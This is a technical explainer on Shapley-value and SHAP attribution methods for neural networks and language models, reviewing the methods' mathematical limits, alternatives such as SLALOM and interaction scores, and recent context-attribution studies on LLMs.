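Attention multiplies computed quantities by each other, first queries by keys and later weights by values. For a single product, the exact multiplier for one factor is the average of the other factor's values on the input and on the reference. With a reference of zero, each factor gets half the credit. Applying this rule backwards through a chain of products can give the wrong Shapley values, even though the rule is exact at each step. In an example without the softmax, one word determines a query, a second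 determines a key and a third determines a value, each equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The output is the product of the three, so each word's Shapley value is 1/3. Working backwards instead gives 1/2 to the word that determines the value and 1/4 to each of the other two.

Each softmax weight depends on every score. The earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave the second token a weight of about 0.24, while a reference with three scores of zero gives it 0.33. Its score has risen by 1, but its weight has fallen by 0.09. The Rescale rule divides the change in weight by the change in score, so it would give a multiplier of −0.09, as though raising a token's own score reduced its weight. The third token's score hasn't changed, so the rule would have to divide by zero. Programmers can avoid this by splitting the softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division, but this adds more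 nonlinear steps to the chain.

Most transformers also use layer normalization, which keeps the numbers in a token's vector on a similar scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread. Because of the division, the effect of one number depends on all the others. Suppose a number is 2 in the reference, where the spread is 1, and 6 in the actual text, where the spread is 2. After division, it rises from 2 to 3. The exact Shapley values are 3 for the number and −2 for the wider spread. A method that treats the spread as a constant 2 assigns 2 to the number and nothing to the spread, so its attributions add up to 2 instead of the actual change of 1.

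Treating attention weights as constants would also simplify the calculation, since attention then becomes a weighted sum of value vectors. But in the example with three words, the third word would get all the credit, even though removing either of the others would reduce the output to zero. A word whose only role is to direct attention to another word gets no credit under this rule.

The open-source shap library includes a Deep SHAP explainer. In the library's 2024 releases, the version for PyTorch, a common system for building networks, issued a warning and used the ordinary gradient for any layer type it had no rule for. For a product of 2 and 3 with a reference of zero, gradients give each factor 6, for a total of 12 when the output is only 6. The library checks totals by default and can catch this kind of error, but not the one in the double-charge example. For text, the library's general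 interface defaulted to the partition explainer, which hides groups of neighbouring words and reruns the whole model. A published "SHAP" plot for a language model may therefore not come from Deep SHAP.

### How accurate it is in practice

Direct measurements of Deep SHAP's error are scarce. Lundberg and Lee compared two versions of DeepLIFT on digits with Kernel SHAP, run with 50,000 samples. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) reported no known exhaustive study of how accurately the fast methods approximate Shapley values in deep networks. It introduced DASP, a slower alternative that estimates a word's average contribution to random groups of each size by passing averages and their uncertainty through the network. The review *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reports that DASP had less bias than DeepLIFT in one experiment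 but supports fewer types of layer. It also describes Shapley Explanation Networks, whose restricted design makes Shapley values easier to calculate.

Chen and colleagues accept that their version, G-DeepSHAP, is biased, and evaluate it mainly by its speed and by ablation, which replaces the highest-scoring inputs and measures the change in output. G-DeepSHAP also works on chains of different models. In one test, a neural network extracted features from images of digits, and a set of boosted trees used them to recognise zeros. When the researchers replaced the top 10% of pixels, G-DeepSHAP did better than Kernel SHAP and LIME and about as well as a slower sampling method. It was also roughly ten times faster than the alternatives. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, a preprint of the same work, report that each of the slower methods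 used 100,000 samples, so the speed advantage depends partly on that number.

A second test used FICO's credit data to simulate a bank whose model relied on a fraud score and a credit score from two other companies. The bank calculated how much each score had contributed and passed the result back, and each company then divided its share among the inputs it had used. No company had to reveal its model. In ablation tests, the resulting attributions were competitive with those of the best alternatives, and G-DeepSHAP was several orders of magnitude faster than those methods.

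These results are weak evidence that the scores are close to Shapley values, because ablation mostly tests whether a method ranks inputs in a useful order. In the double-charge example, deleting either word lowers the output from 1 to 0, so scores of 0.90 and 0.10 would do as well in an ablation test as the correct 0.50 and 0.50. A direct test would compare Deep SHAP's scores with exact Shapley values on short texts. A 12-word complaint has only 4,096 possible groups of words, few enough to run the model on all of them.

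Even if Deep SHAP matched the exact Shapley values perfectly, those values might not describe the model well. The exact score for "twice" is 0.50, but deleting the word lowers the output by 1, so the score doesn't predict the effect of deletion, as with "not bad". A faster or more accurate approximation can't fix this, and a poor ablation result doesn't by itself show whether the problem comes from the approximation or the Shapley value.

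Shrikumar, Chen and their colleagues tested networks that processed images, DNA and tables. None was a transformer, so their results don't establish how well Deep SHAP works for language models. Chen and colleagues recommend their method for debugging and for finding leads to investigate. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) uses Deep SHAP for debugging, to locate the neurons that may be causing a network's faults. For high-stakes decisions, Chen and colleagues suggest running a slower method until its estimates converge or, citing Rudin, using an interpretable model.

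## What a single score per word cannot express

Using SHAP scores to predict what a model would do without some of the words treats the model as additive, meaning that each word adds a fixed number of points and the output is their total. As the "not bad" example showed, these predictions fail when the model isn't additive, even if the scores are exact. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that simple transformers can't be additive, except in trivial cases.

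### Why attention isn't additive

Suppose an additive model gives "perfect" 1.5 points. The text "perfect" then scores 1.5, and "perfect perfect" scores 3. A one-layer transformer with no information about position produces the same output for both texts. In the first, attention puts all its weight on the only token. In the second, both tokens have the same key, so each gets a weight of 1/2. They also have the same value vector, and the average of two identical vectors is that same vector, so the rest of the network receives the same input for both texts. With *k* copies, each weight is 1/*k* and the result is the same.

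The argument also holds for several heads, because each takes its own average, and for several layers, because the copies still have identical vectors after every layer. The only additive functions such a network can compute are those whose output is constant or depends on the first token alone.

The proof doesn't cover real transformers, which encode position and so could in principle distinguish one "perfect" from two. But Leemann and colleagues argue that the feed-forward part would have to undo the softmax for far more texts than a network of practical size could handle. To test this, they trained unmodified models (BERT, GPT-2 and a smaller version of BERT) on an invented dataset with a vocabulary of ten words, each worth a fixed number of points between −1.5 and 1.5. For texts that repeated "perfect", the transformers' outputs barely changed with length, however many layers they had.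 A small network without attention learned to add up the points fairly well.

The researchers also calculated SHAP scores for these texts. Every copy of "perfect" should have scored 1.5, but for BERT and GPT-2 the scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. The transformers hadn't learned the rule, so the discrepancy isn't necessarily an error in SHAP. But a scientist who uses SHAP on a transformer to discover an additive pattern in her data may get the wrong numbers.

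The proof compares texts of different lengths, so it applies most directly to explanations that represent a missing word by deleting it. If a mask token replaces the word instead, the length stays the same, so a head that gave every token equal weight would always divide by the same number and its output would be additive. In trained heads, the attention weights depend on the words, so additivity usually fails with masks too, but the proof doesn't show this.

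### Two scores per word

Leemann and colleagues propose an alternative called SLALOM, short for softmax-linked additive log odds model. It gives each word a value, which is the output for that word alone, and an importance, which determines how much the word counts beside others. For a text of several words, SLALOM puts the importances through a softmax and uses the resulting weights to average the values:

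output = Σ αᵢ × valueᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(importanceᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(importanceⱼ).

The output is the log odds, the difference between the logits for the two possible labels. Suppose "excellent" has a value of 3 and an importance of 2, and "the" has a value of 1 and an importance of 0. Together they get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, for an output of 2.76. "Excellent" alone gives an output of 3, so adding "the" lowers the output even though its value is positive, which can't happen in an additive model. Repeating "excellent" when it is the only word doesn't change the output, as in the simple transformer.

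However, SLALOM can't describe "not bad". Its output is an average of the words' values, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest. With values of −1 for "not" and −3 for "bad", no choice of importances can produce the actual output of 2. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM scores single tokens and doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

In theory, scoring a vocabulary of *n* words takes only 2*n* − 1 runs of the model, with *n* runs on single words to find the values and *n* − 1 on pairs to find the importances. This exact method is numerically unstable, so SLALOM instead fits the scores to many more texts. One version uses random two-word texts, and a slower one uses copies of the text being explained with a few words removed.

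On sentiment classifiers, the slower version of SLALOM predicted the effect of removing up to ten random words with up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. It had an advantage because it was fitted on the same kind of change that the test used, while SHAP averages over texts with any number of words missing. In a separate test of word rankings in film reviews, SLALOM and SHAP tied at 0.032, where lower is better. With 5,000 samples, SHAP took 11.6 seconds per text, and the two versions of SLALOM took 2.0 and 3.8 seconds.

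It is less clear that the two scores measure different things. Values agreed better than importances with the word weights of a simple word-counting model (average correlations of 0.64 and 0.34). Importances were only slightly better than values at predicting which words people had marked as relevant (averages of 0.724 and 0.716, where 0.5 is chance), although they were supposed to be better at this. On the one larger transformer, BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters, values did slightly better.

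### The same score for opposite behaviour

People often read a positive score as a sign that more of the input would raise the output. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give a model with a single input for which this is false:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)².

The input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes the average output 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so her Shapley value is 2. That is the model's highest possible output, and raising x any further lowers it. The model f(x) = 2x also has an average output of 0 and gives her an output of 2, so her Shapley value is again 2, but with this model raising x increases the output. She can't tell from the Shapley value which of the two models produced it.

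The SHAP score isn't meant to answer this question. It compares a model's output for the person with the model's average output, and both models' outputs are 2 above average. But people who use SHAP don't always understand it that way. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

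Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn such examples into a general result. It covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. This is the efficiency property of Shapley values.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of functions that each use one input, then each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

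SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds when one input changes by up to a distance δ, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is her chance of recognising the first behaviour, in the worst case over all models in the class that have it. Sensitivity is the same for the second behaviour. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for turning scores into decisions,

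specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin already reaches this limit, since she is right half the time whether the model's output rises or falls. A user who is right at least 90% of the time on every model whose output rises will be right at most about 10% of the time on some models whose output falls.

The theorem requires that the input can vary continuously around its actual value and that part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. It also requires a class of models rich enough to include models that behave in either of the two ways within that range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both, because changing the model's output far from the input can change the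 score without affecting the model's behaviour nearby.

Slack and colleagues, whom Kumar and colleagues cite, did something similar on purpose. They built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. In recourse, a rejected applicant wants to know whether raising or lowering an input would help her. In the search for spurious features, an analyst wants to know whether a model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. For very small changes, the plain gradient can always show whether the model responds, but SHAP and integrated gradients can't.

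The theorem shows that SHAP's scores alone come with no guarantee. It doesn't show that they are wrong, or that they mislead half the time, for a particular trained model and input. Someone who knows more about the model can do better, and for a linear model the scores show exactly how the output responds. The theorem also doesn't directly cover word deletion, because a word that is either present or masked has only two possible values, and Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof would extend to discrete inputs only if those inputs could take more than a few values.

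Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, to test whether the worst case matters in practice. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at both tasks in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to chance on images. They tested no language models, so their experiments don't measure how large the problem is for text.

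### Credit for inputs that don't matter

Kumar and colleagues also object to how Shapley values divide credit when inputs interact. Suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average zero, and their values are 10 and 0.1. The output is 1. With either input unknown, the expected output is 0, so each input gets a score of 0.5, half the output. The two inputs would share the output equally whatever their values, so the scores carry no information beyond the output itself. The equal split doesn't help anyone decide which input to change, though one could defend it on the grounds that neither input affects the expected output without the other.

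In their next example, inputs A and B are worth 6 together and nothing separately, so each gets 3. If the data also contain C, an exact copy of B, conditional Shapley values give A 4 points and B and C 1 each. B and its copy now have 2 points between them instead of 3, although the model's behaviour on real data is the same. If B were a protected characteristic and C a harmless-looking substitute for it, two auditors could report different amounts of influence depending on which columns they had included. To fix this, Frye and colleagues average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If C is known to follow from B, C then gets nothing and A and B get 3 each, as before. This method requires the analyst to know the causal order, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation.

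Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, make a stronger claim, that exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above relevant ones. Their example has four yes-or-no inputs. In the retailer's terms, suppose a program flags a complaint for review if the writer is not a trade customer and the complaint mentions exactly one of three recalled products. A private customer writes in and mentions none of them, so the program doesn't flag her complaint. Her customer type makes no difference, because without a recalled product the program wouldn't flag a trade customer's complaint either. Mentioning any one of the products would have changed the result. If all 16 combinations of inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are:

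| Input | Would changing it alone alter the result? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Not a trade customer | No | 0.17 |
| Each of the three products not mentioned | Yes | −0.12 |

Customer type gets the largest score because the scores are averaged over other possible complaints. The program flags 3 of the 16 combinations, and all 3 are among the 8 that come from private customers. Learning that the customer is private therefore doubles the expected output, from 3/16 to 3/8.

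Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. Each function has 16 cases, one for each combination of input values. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant input had a larger score, ignoring the sign, than a relevant one in at least one case. Across all the functions, this happened in about 10% of cases. Most of these functions are arbitrary, and nobody would train a model to compute them, so neither figure measures how often the problem occurs in practice.

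The dispute is partly about what "irrelevant" means. Marques-Silva and Huang call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose actual values guarantee the output. Customer type is irrelevant by this definition, because the absence of all three products is enough to guarantee the output. *The Explanation Game* (2019), which develops a version of Shapley explanations, calls an input irrelevant if it never affects the model's output, and always gives such an input a score of zero. Customer type does affect the output for other complaints, so by this second definition it deserves some credit. That credit could be useful to an auditor who wants to know what the program responds to in general, but it would mislead the customer if she asked why the program hadn't flagged her complaint.

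A second possible defence is that the signs differ. The three inputs that kept the complaint from being flagged have negative scores, and the positive score would mean that customer type pushed towards flagging it. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that customer type neither produced this result nor could have changed it, so its score should be zero. They also found reversals between inputs with the same sign in 11.7% of the functions.

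*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) shows that SHAP scores can be similarly unsatisfactory for a regression tree with only two inputs. Suppose such a tree outputs 1 whenever the first input is 1. When the first input is 0, it outputs 4 if the second is 0 and 0 if the second is 1. When both inputs are 1, only the first matters, because it fixes the output at 1. But if all combinations are equally likely, the first input gets a Shapley value of 0 and the second gets −0.5.

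The paper proposes to fix the problem by redefining SHAP scores to resemble an index of voting power, in which a group of voters either wins or loses. For example, a group of inputs could have a payoff of 1 if its values guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. The first input would then get the full score of 1 and the second would get 0. For a language model, though, confirming such a guarantee would mean checking every text that contains the given words. According to *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), which restates the critics' case, researchers have since found misleading scores in regression models and in models whose output changes smoothly.

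### Scores for combinations of words

An explanation can also give scores to groups of words. For two words, the interaction is the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. For "not bad" this is 2 − (−1) − (−3) + 0 = 6. Together with scores of −1 for "not" and −3 for "bad", this interaction reproduces all four outputs exactly, which one score per word cannot do.

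Interactions also account for words that can replace each other. If either "charged" or "refund" is enough for an output of 1, each word scores 1 and their interaction is −1. Deleting one word removes its score of 1 and the interaction of −1, so the explanation correctly predicts no change. Deleting both words removes all three values, so it correctly predicts that the output falls by 1.

In longer texts, the interaction between two words can depend on which other words are present. The Möbius coefficient measures the interaction with no other words present, as in the calculation above, while the Banzhaf interaction index averages it over all groups of other words.

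The difficulty is the number of groups. A 1,000-word text has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million groups of three. *SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few groups matter much and searches for them with a sparse Fourier transform. Here, a group's Fourier coefficient is half the difference between the model's average output when an even number of the group's words are present and its average output when the number is odd. For "not bad", the averages are 1 and −2, so the coefficient is 1.5.

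*SPEX* uses Fourier coefficients rather than Möbius coefficients because they are less sensitive to small irregularities in the model's output. The Möbius coefficient of a ten-word group adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs. If each output had an independent error of about 0.1, the total error would be about 3.2. A Fourier coefficient averages the outputs, which keeps its error small.

According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor designed to need fewer runs of the model, SPEX was the first robust method for finding interactions among about 1,000 inputs. Its success depends on sparsity, and *ProxySPEX* cites earlier work which found that transformers tend to have sparse Fourier transforms. The original 2014 algorithm failed on every problem that *SPEX* considers. The evidence for the modified version is experimental, and *SPEX* leaves a theoretical analysis to future work. Like Shapley values,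 interaction scores depend on what replaces an absent word, and an explanation with several hundred scores may be hard to follow.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with a precise question and running the model until the answer is clear. To check whether it responds to a certain input, an analyst can draw random values of that input from the range of interest and see whether the output ever changes noticeably. This never raises a false alarm. If the output can't change faster than a rate L, and any real effect reaches at least ε within a distance δ, they put the chance of detecting it in *n* runs at

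1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of finding the effect, and five runs have a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect with over 90% probability takes roughly 20,000 runs.

Many questions about text take much less computation to answer. If a customer asks whether her complaint would still have gone to billing without the word "refund", the retailer can delete the word and run the network once more. The answer is exact for that edit, but it doesn't show what would happen if she rephrased the sentence. To find out whether any polite rewording would have changed the result, the retailer would have to decide which rewordings count and test a sample of them, and it could still miss one that changes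 the result.

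## Shapley attribution applied to large language models

Most of the examples so far involve models that output a number, such as a billing logit. A generative model writes text, and may write something different each time it runs. To calculate Shapley values for it, an analyst has to decide which parts of the input are the players, how to turn the output into a payoff, and how to handle the randomness. Researchers make these decisions differently, so two tools that report Shapley values may measure different things. In a 2026 comparison, methods that delete passages mostly did better than a Shapley-based method at finding the text that an answer depended on.

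### Choosing the players

Suppose the retailer also has an assistant that answers customers' questions from its policy documents. A customer asks how long refunds take, the program gives the model her question and three policy passages, and the model answers "14 days". The players could be tokens, words, sentences or whole passages. Three passages have only eight subsets, but 20 words have 1,048,576, and running the model on all of them would take 12 days at one second per run. *Shapley in Context*, by Chen and Guo, treats each heading in the risk section of a company's annual report as one player. Among large US companies, these sections average about 13.5 pages but have only about five headings, which makes 32 subsets.

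Adding up the Shapley values of small players generally doesn't give the value of the larger player they make up. Suppose the first passage states the refund period twice, the second states it once, and any one statement is enough for the model to answer "14 days". If each statement is a player, each gets a third of the credit, so the first passage gets two thirds in total, but if each passage is a player, these two get half each. Both calculations are correct, but scoring by statement gives a passage more credit for repeating itself.

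### Choosing the payoff

An analyst who can see the model's probabilities can keep the answer fixed and measure how likely the model is to give it with each subset of passages. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log P(answer) = Σ log P(tokenₜ | prompt and earlier tokens).

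If removing a passage lowers the answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.06, the natural logarithm of that probability falls by 2.3. It falls by the same amount if the probability drops from 0.006 to 0.0006, although the model would rarely have given that answer even with the passage included.

The logit of a single token is simpler to use, but it can rise without making the token more likely. If a passage adds 2 to every logit, including that of "14", the softmax produces the same probabilities. The difference between two logits avoids this problem, but it only explains why the model preferred one token to another, such as "14" to "30".

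If a model returns only text, the analyst can compare texts instead. A second model turns each answer into a vector, and the payoff is the cosine similarity between the new answer's vector and the original's, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The similarity can stay high despite an important change, since "Refunds take 14 days" and "Refunds take 40 days" differ by one token and may have very similar vectors. It can also fall when the model gives the same answer in different words.

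### When the answer changes from run to run

Randomness affects the payoff only if the model writes a new answer for each subset. If the answer is fixed, the model can calculate its probability without sampling tokens. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, study which properties of Shapley values still hold when the model writes new answers. In their experiments, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini reads a list of symptoms and names the most likely disease. Each symptom is a player, and the payoff is the similarity between the answer for a subset and the answer for the full list.

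Efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the full change in payoff, no longer holds. Suppose a patient has a rash and a fever, and the payoff is 1 with both symptoms, 0.2 with neither and 0.5 with fever alone. The calculation uses the payoff for rash alone twice, once when rash joins first and once when fever joins second. If the model's answers produce 0.6 the first time and 0.8 the second, rash gets 0.45 and fever gets 0.25. These add up to 0.70, although the payoff rose by 0.80.

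A program can avoid this by storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it. Naudot and colleagues compare this method with two that need less computation. A sliding window calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring players at a time while keeping all the others in the text, and leave-one-out deletes each player once.

| Method | Runs for 20 players | Scores add up | Equal players get equal scores | Players with no effect get zero |
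|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, new answer every time | 20,971,520 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values, stored answers | 1,048,576 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window of three, stored answers | up to 144 | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | 21 | No | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns offer limited reassurance, because the guarantees apply only to the payoffs that the program happened to record. A symptom is certain to get zero only if adding it never changed a recorded payoff. Even if the model ignores a symptom, random variation in the wording of its answers can give that symptom a small positive or negative score. Storing answers doesn't prevent this, because the program stores one random answer with the symptom and another without it. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing answers may also make the model seem less random than it is. Averaging several answers for each subset reduces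 the noise but requires more runs.

The methods that need less compute can miss inputs that substitute for each other, such as "charged" and "refund" when either word is enough for billing. Leave-one-out gives each word zero instead of its Shapley value of 1/2. A sliding window does the same if the words are too far apart to fit in one window, because one of them always stays in the text.

On the symptom lists, the method with stored answers matched the full Shapley calculation most consistently. Leave-one-out varied considerably with the number of symptoms, and a window of three was in between. Naudot and colleagues conclude that a small window may be a good compromise, since accuracy doesn't fall in proportion as the window shrinks. But they measured accuracy as agreement with the full Shapley calculation, which used the same text-similarity payoff, so the results don't show whether the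 scores identify the symptoms that would change the diagnosis.

### TokenShapley and its exact values

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, calculate exact Shapley values for every token in a document without running the language model on any subset. They do this by replacing the model with a simpler predictor that looks up similar text:

1. For each token in the document, store the token together with a vector that represents the words before it.
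2. To explain one token of the answer, compute a vector for the question and the part of the answer that comes before that token.
3. Find the ten stored tokens whose preceding words have the most similar vectors.
4. For any subset of stored tokens, predict the one with the most similar vector. The payoff is 1 if it matches the answer's token and 0 otherwise.
5. Calculate the Shapley values of this lookup. An efficient counting method makes this possible without going through every subset.

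Suppose the retailer wants to know where "14" came from, and the lookup finds three stored tokens, with the most similar first:

| Preceding words | Stored token | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| "Refunds arrive within" | 14 | 0.83 |
| "Exchanges arrive within" | 5 | −0.17 |
| "Customers can return goods within" | 14 | 0.33 |

The third token gets credit because the lookup would still predict "14" if only that token were present. The second gets a negative score because it would lead the lookup to the wrong answer if the first were missing. These values are exact for the lookup, just as a surrogate's rules are exact for the surrogate, but TokenShapley never tests whether the language model would change its answer without any of these passages. Its scores may therefore be unfaithful to the language model.

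The published results mostly test whether the method finds text that supports an answer. On QuoteSum, a dataset where people marked the source passage for each key phrase, TokenShapley chose the right passage 92.5% of the time for Llama 3 8B, compared with 83.9% for a direct comparison of the model's hidden states. On news summaries, Xiao and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less likely the model was to produce the same summary. For Llama 3 8B, the log probability fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley and 1.38 for ContextCite, which fits a weighted sum to the effects of removing random sets of sentences. ContextCite has an advantage on this test because it optimises for the same measure, but the test is also closer to measuring what the model relied on than a comparison with human-marked passages is.

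### Company risk scores

Chen and Guo defend Shapley values with a fixed baseline by arguing that they agree with financial common sense. Besides the guarantee about positive words described earlier, they prove that if one word produces at least as high an output as another in every context, its score is at least as high. For example, when "stable" replaced "strong" in the earlier FinBERT sentence, "stable" scored 0.57, whereas "strong" had scored 0.95. The score of "earnings" rose from 0.05 to 0.34, so a word's score can change a lot when only its neighbour changes. They also prove that scores for the same word are comparable between models under a similar condition, but scores for different words in different models are not.

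Chen and Guo argue that if a method behaves as experts expect in simple cases, people can trust it more in complicated ones. That is mainly an argument for plausibility. The guarantees link the scores to the model's outputs, but only when a condition holds in every context. An analyst who has checked every context already has the information the guarantee summarises.

Chen and Guo's method can still help find faults in a model. BART-Large-MNLI, a text classifier, gave the quantitative hedge fund Voleon a 64% probability of being a technology company and a 14% probability of being in finance. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" added 0.50 to the technology probability, while "quantitative investment management" added only 0.11 to the finance probability. They suggest that the model responds too weakly to some financial terms and may need further training.

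In their largest experiment, Chen and Guo asked ChatGPT-5.2 to rate the risk described in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10, and averaged the Shapley values over 30 runs. Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report got a 10, of which credit risks contributed 4.04 and market and liquidity risks 2.75. The bank collapsed in March 2023, and Chen and Guo consider the result reasonable because the report had warned about both kinds of risk. However, ChatGPT-5.2 is much newer than the collapse, and its training data probably included accounts of it, so the rating may partly reflect those accounts. Wells Fargo, which didn't collapse, also got a 10.

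The 95% confidence interval for Silicon Valley Bank's credit risks was narrow, from 3.92 to 4.15, but it covers only the variation between runs. When Chen and Guo regrouped Wells Fargo's risks under a common set of headings, its credit score rose from 2.16 to 3.18, partly because some mortgage risks now counted as credit risks. The choice of which risks to group together as players therefore mattered far more than the variation between runs. In a separate check, removing the highest-scoring headings changed the ratings much more than removing the lowest-scoring ones, so the ranking does contain information about what affects the rating.

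### Comparisons with deletion, gradients and attention

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares TokenShapley with three methods based on removing text: ContextCite; AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out; and TracLLM, which combines a search through long documents with leave-one-out scores. The table shows how well each method's scores predict which removals will most affect Llama 3 8B's answers on two sets of questions and a set of news articles. A value of 1 means perfect prediction.

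| Method | TyDiQA (questions) | HotpotQA (questions) | CNN/Daily Mail (news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

TokenShapley also came last on this measure for the other two models, which have 8 and 32 billion parameters. Trinh and colleagues point out that the comparison favours methods that learn from removals. Their version of TokenShapley also compares the language model's own hidden states, so it may differ from the original. TokenShapley replaces the language model with a lookup, so its poor result doesn't show that Shapley values calculated from the model's own answers would do as badly.

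A second test measured accuracy on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. Given only the passage that TokenShapley ranked first, Llama 3 8B kept 46% of the accuracy gain from the full context. Removing that passage from the full context reduced the gain by only 6%. With TracLLM's top passage alone, the model kept 50% of the gain, and removing that passage reduced the gain by 75%. TokenShapley had therefore often found a useful passage, but the model could do without it.

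A model can do without a passage if it has already learned the answer. To study this, Trinh and colleagues trained each model further on some of the cybersecurity documents and compared the rankings before and after. Agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. They also tried to use the scores to identify passages containing information the model had learned in training, but the best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

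Trinh and colleagues call the changed scores unfaithful because the passages support the answer as much as before. But a lower score can be correct by the definition of faithfulness used earlier, since removing the passage now has less effect. Their stronger point is that a low score is ambiguous, because the passage may be irrelevant or the model may have already learned the information in it. If software discards passages with low scores, it may discard evidence that a customer needs to check the answer.

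There is less evidence on gradients and attention. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) summarises earlier research as finding that attention is often unreliable and that gradients and text changes are more informative. It describes SHAP as rigorous but slow. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) says that the computation SHAP needs for long texts limits its use at scale. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* includes gradient SHAP, a faster approximation that resembles integrated gradients, but the paper uses only seven prompts.

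Faithfulness tests can also favour some methods unfairly. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method can do better because the test leaves more of the text in place. For example, if each word's score determines its chance of staying, a method that gives nearly every word a high score keeps most of the text. The paper proposes comparing methods only when they keep the same share of the input on average.

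### SHAP scores for internal features

Analysts can also treat parts of a model's hidden state as players. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, using short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. They compared SHAP scores with the effects of changing the model directly:

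1. Take the hidden state of each review's last token after layer 7, and use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split hidden states into simpler parts, to convert it into 32,768 features.
2. Train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from these features whether the review is positive. One probe is linear, and the other is a neural network with one hidden layer.
3. Calculate SHAP scores for each probe, using 100 training reviews as references, and average them over 2,000 other reviews. For the neural network, this step uses Deep SHAP.
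4. Steer the language model by increasing one feature at a time, and measure the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".
5. Compare the scores with these changes for 116 features that the linear probe uses and that are active in at least 5% of reviews.

The linear probe classified 76.1% of reviews correctly and the neural network 73.5%. In the table, importance is the rank correlation between the sizes of the scores and the sizes of the steering effects. Direction also accounts for their signs. Asterisks mark results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

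| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | Deep SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient × difference from the average | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural network | Size of probe weights | −0.011 | n/a |

SHAP therefore partly identified which features had large effects, but showed almost nothing about whether they made the model more positive or more negative. The probe's own weights, which needed no extra computation, were much better for direction. For the neural network, SHAP and the two gradient methods agreed with each other more closely (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than any of them agreed with the steering effects, so agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that they are right.

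The result for direction says less about SHAP than it seems to, because of how Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the scores. In a linear model, as noted earlier, an input's SHAP score is its weight times its distance from the reference average. Averaging these scores over the 2,000 reviews gives

weight × (average in the 2,000 reviews − average in the 100 reference reviews).

Both groups are random samples from the same collection, so the difference in brackets is mostly due to chance. A feature with a weight of 2 might average 0.50 in one sample and 0.52 in the other. Its score would be −0.04, even though increasing the feature raises the probe's output. The weight's sign gives the direction of that change, which is closer to what steering measures.

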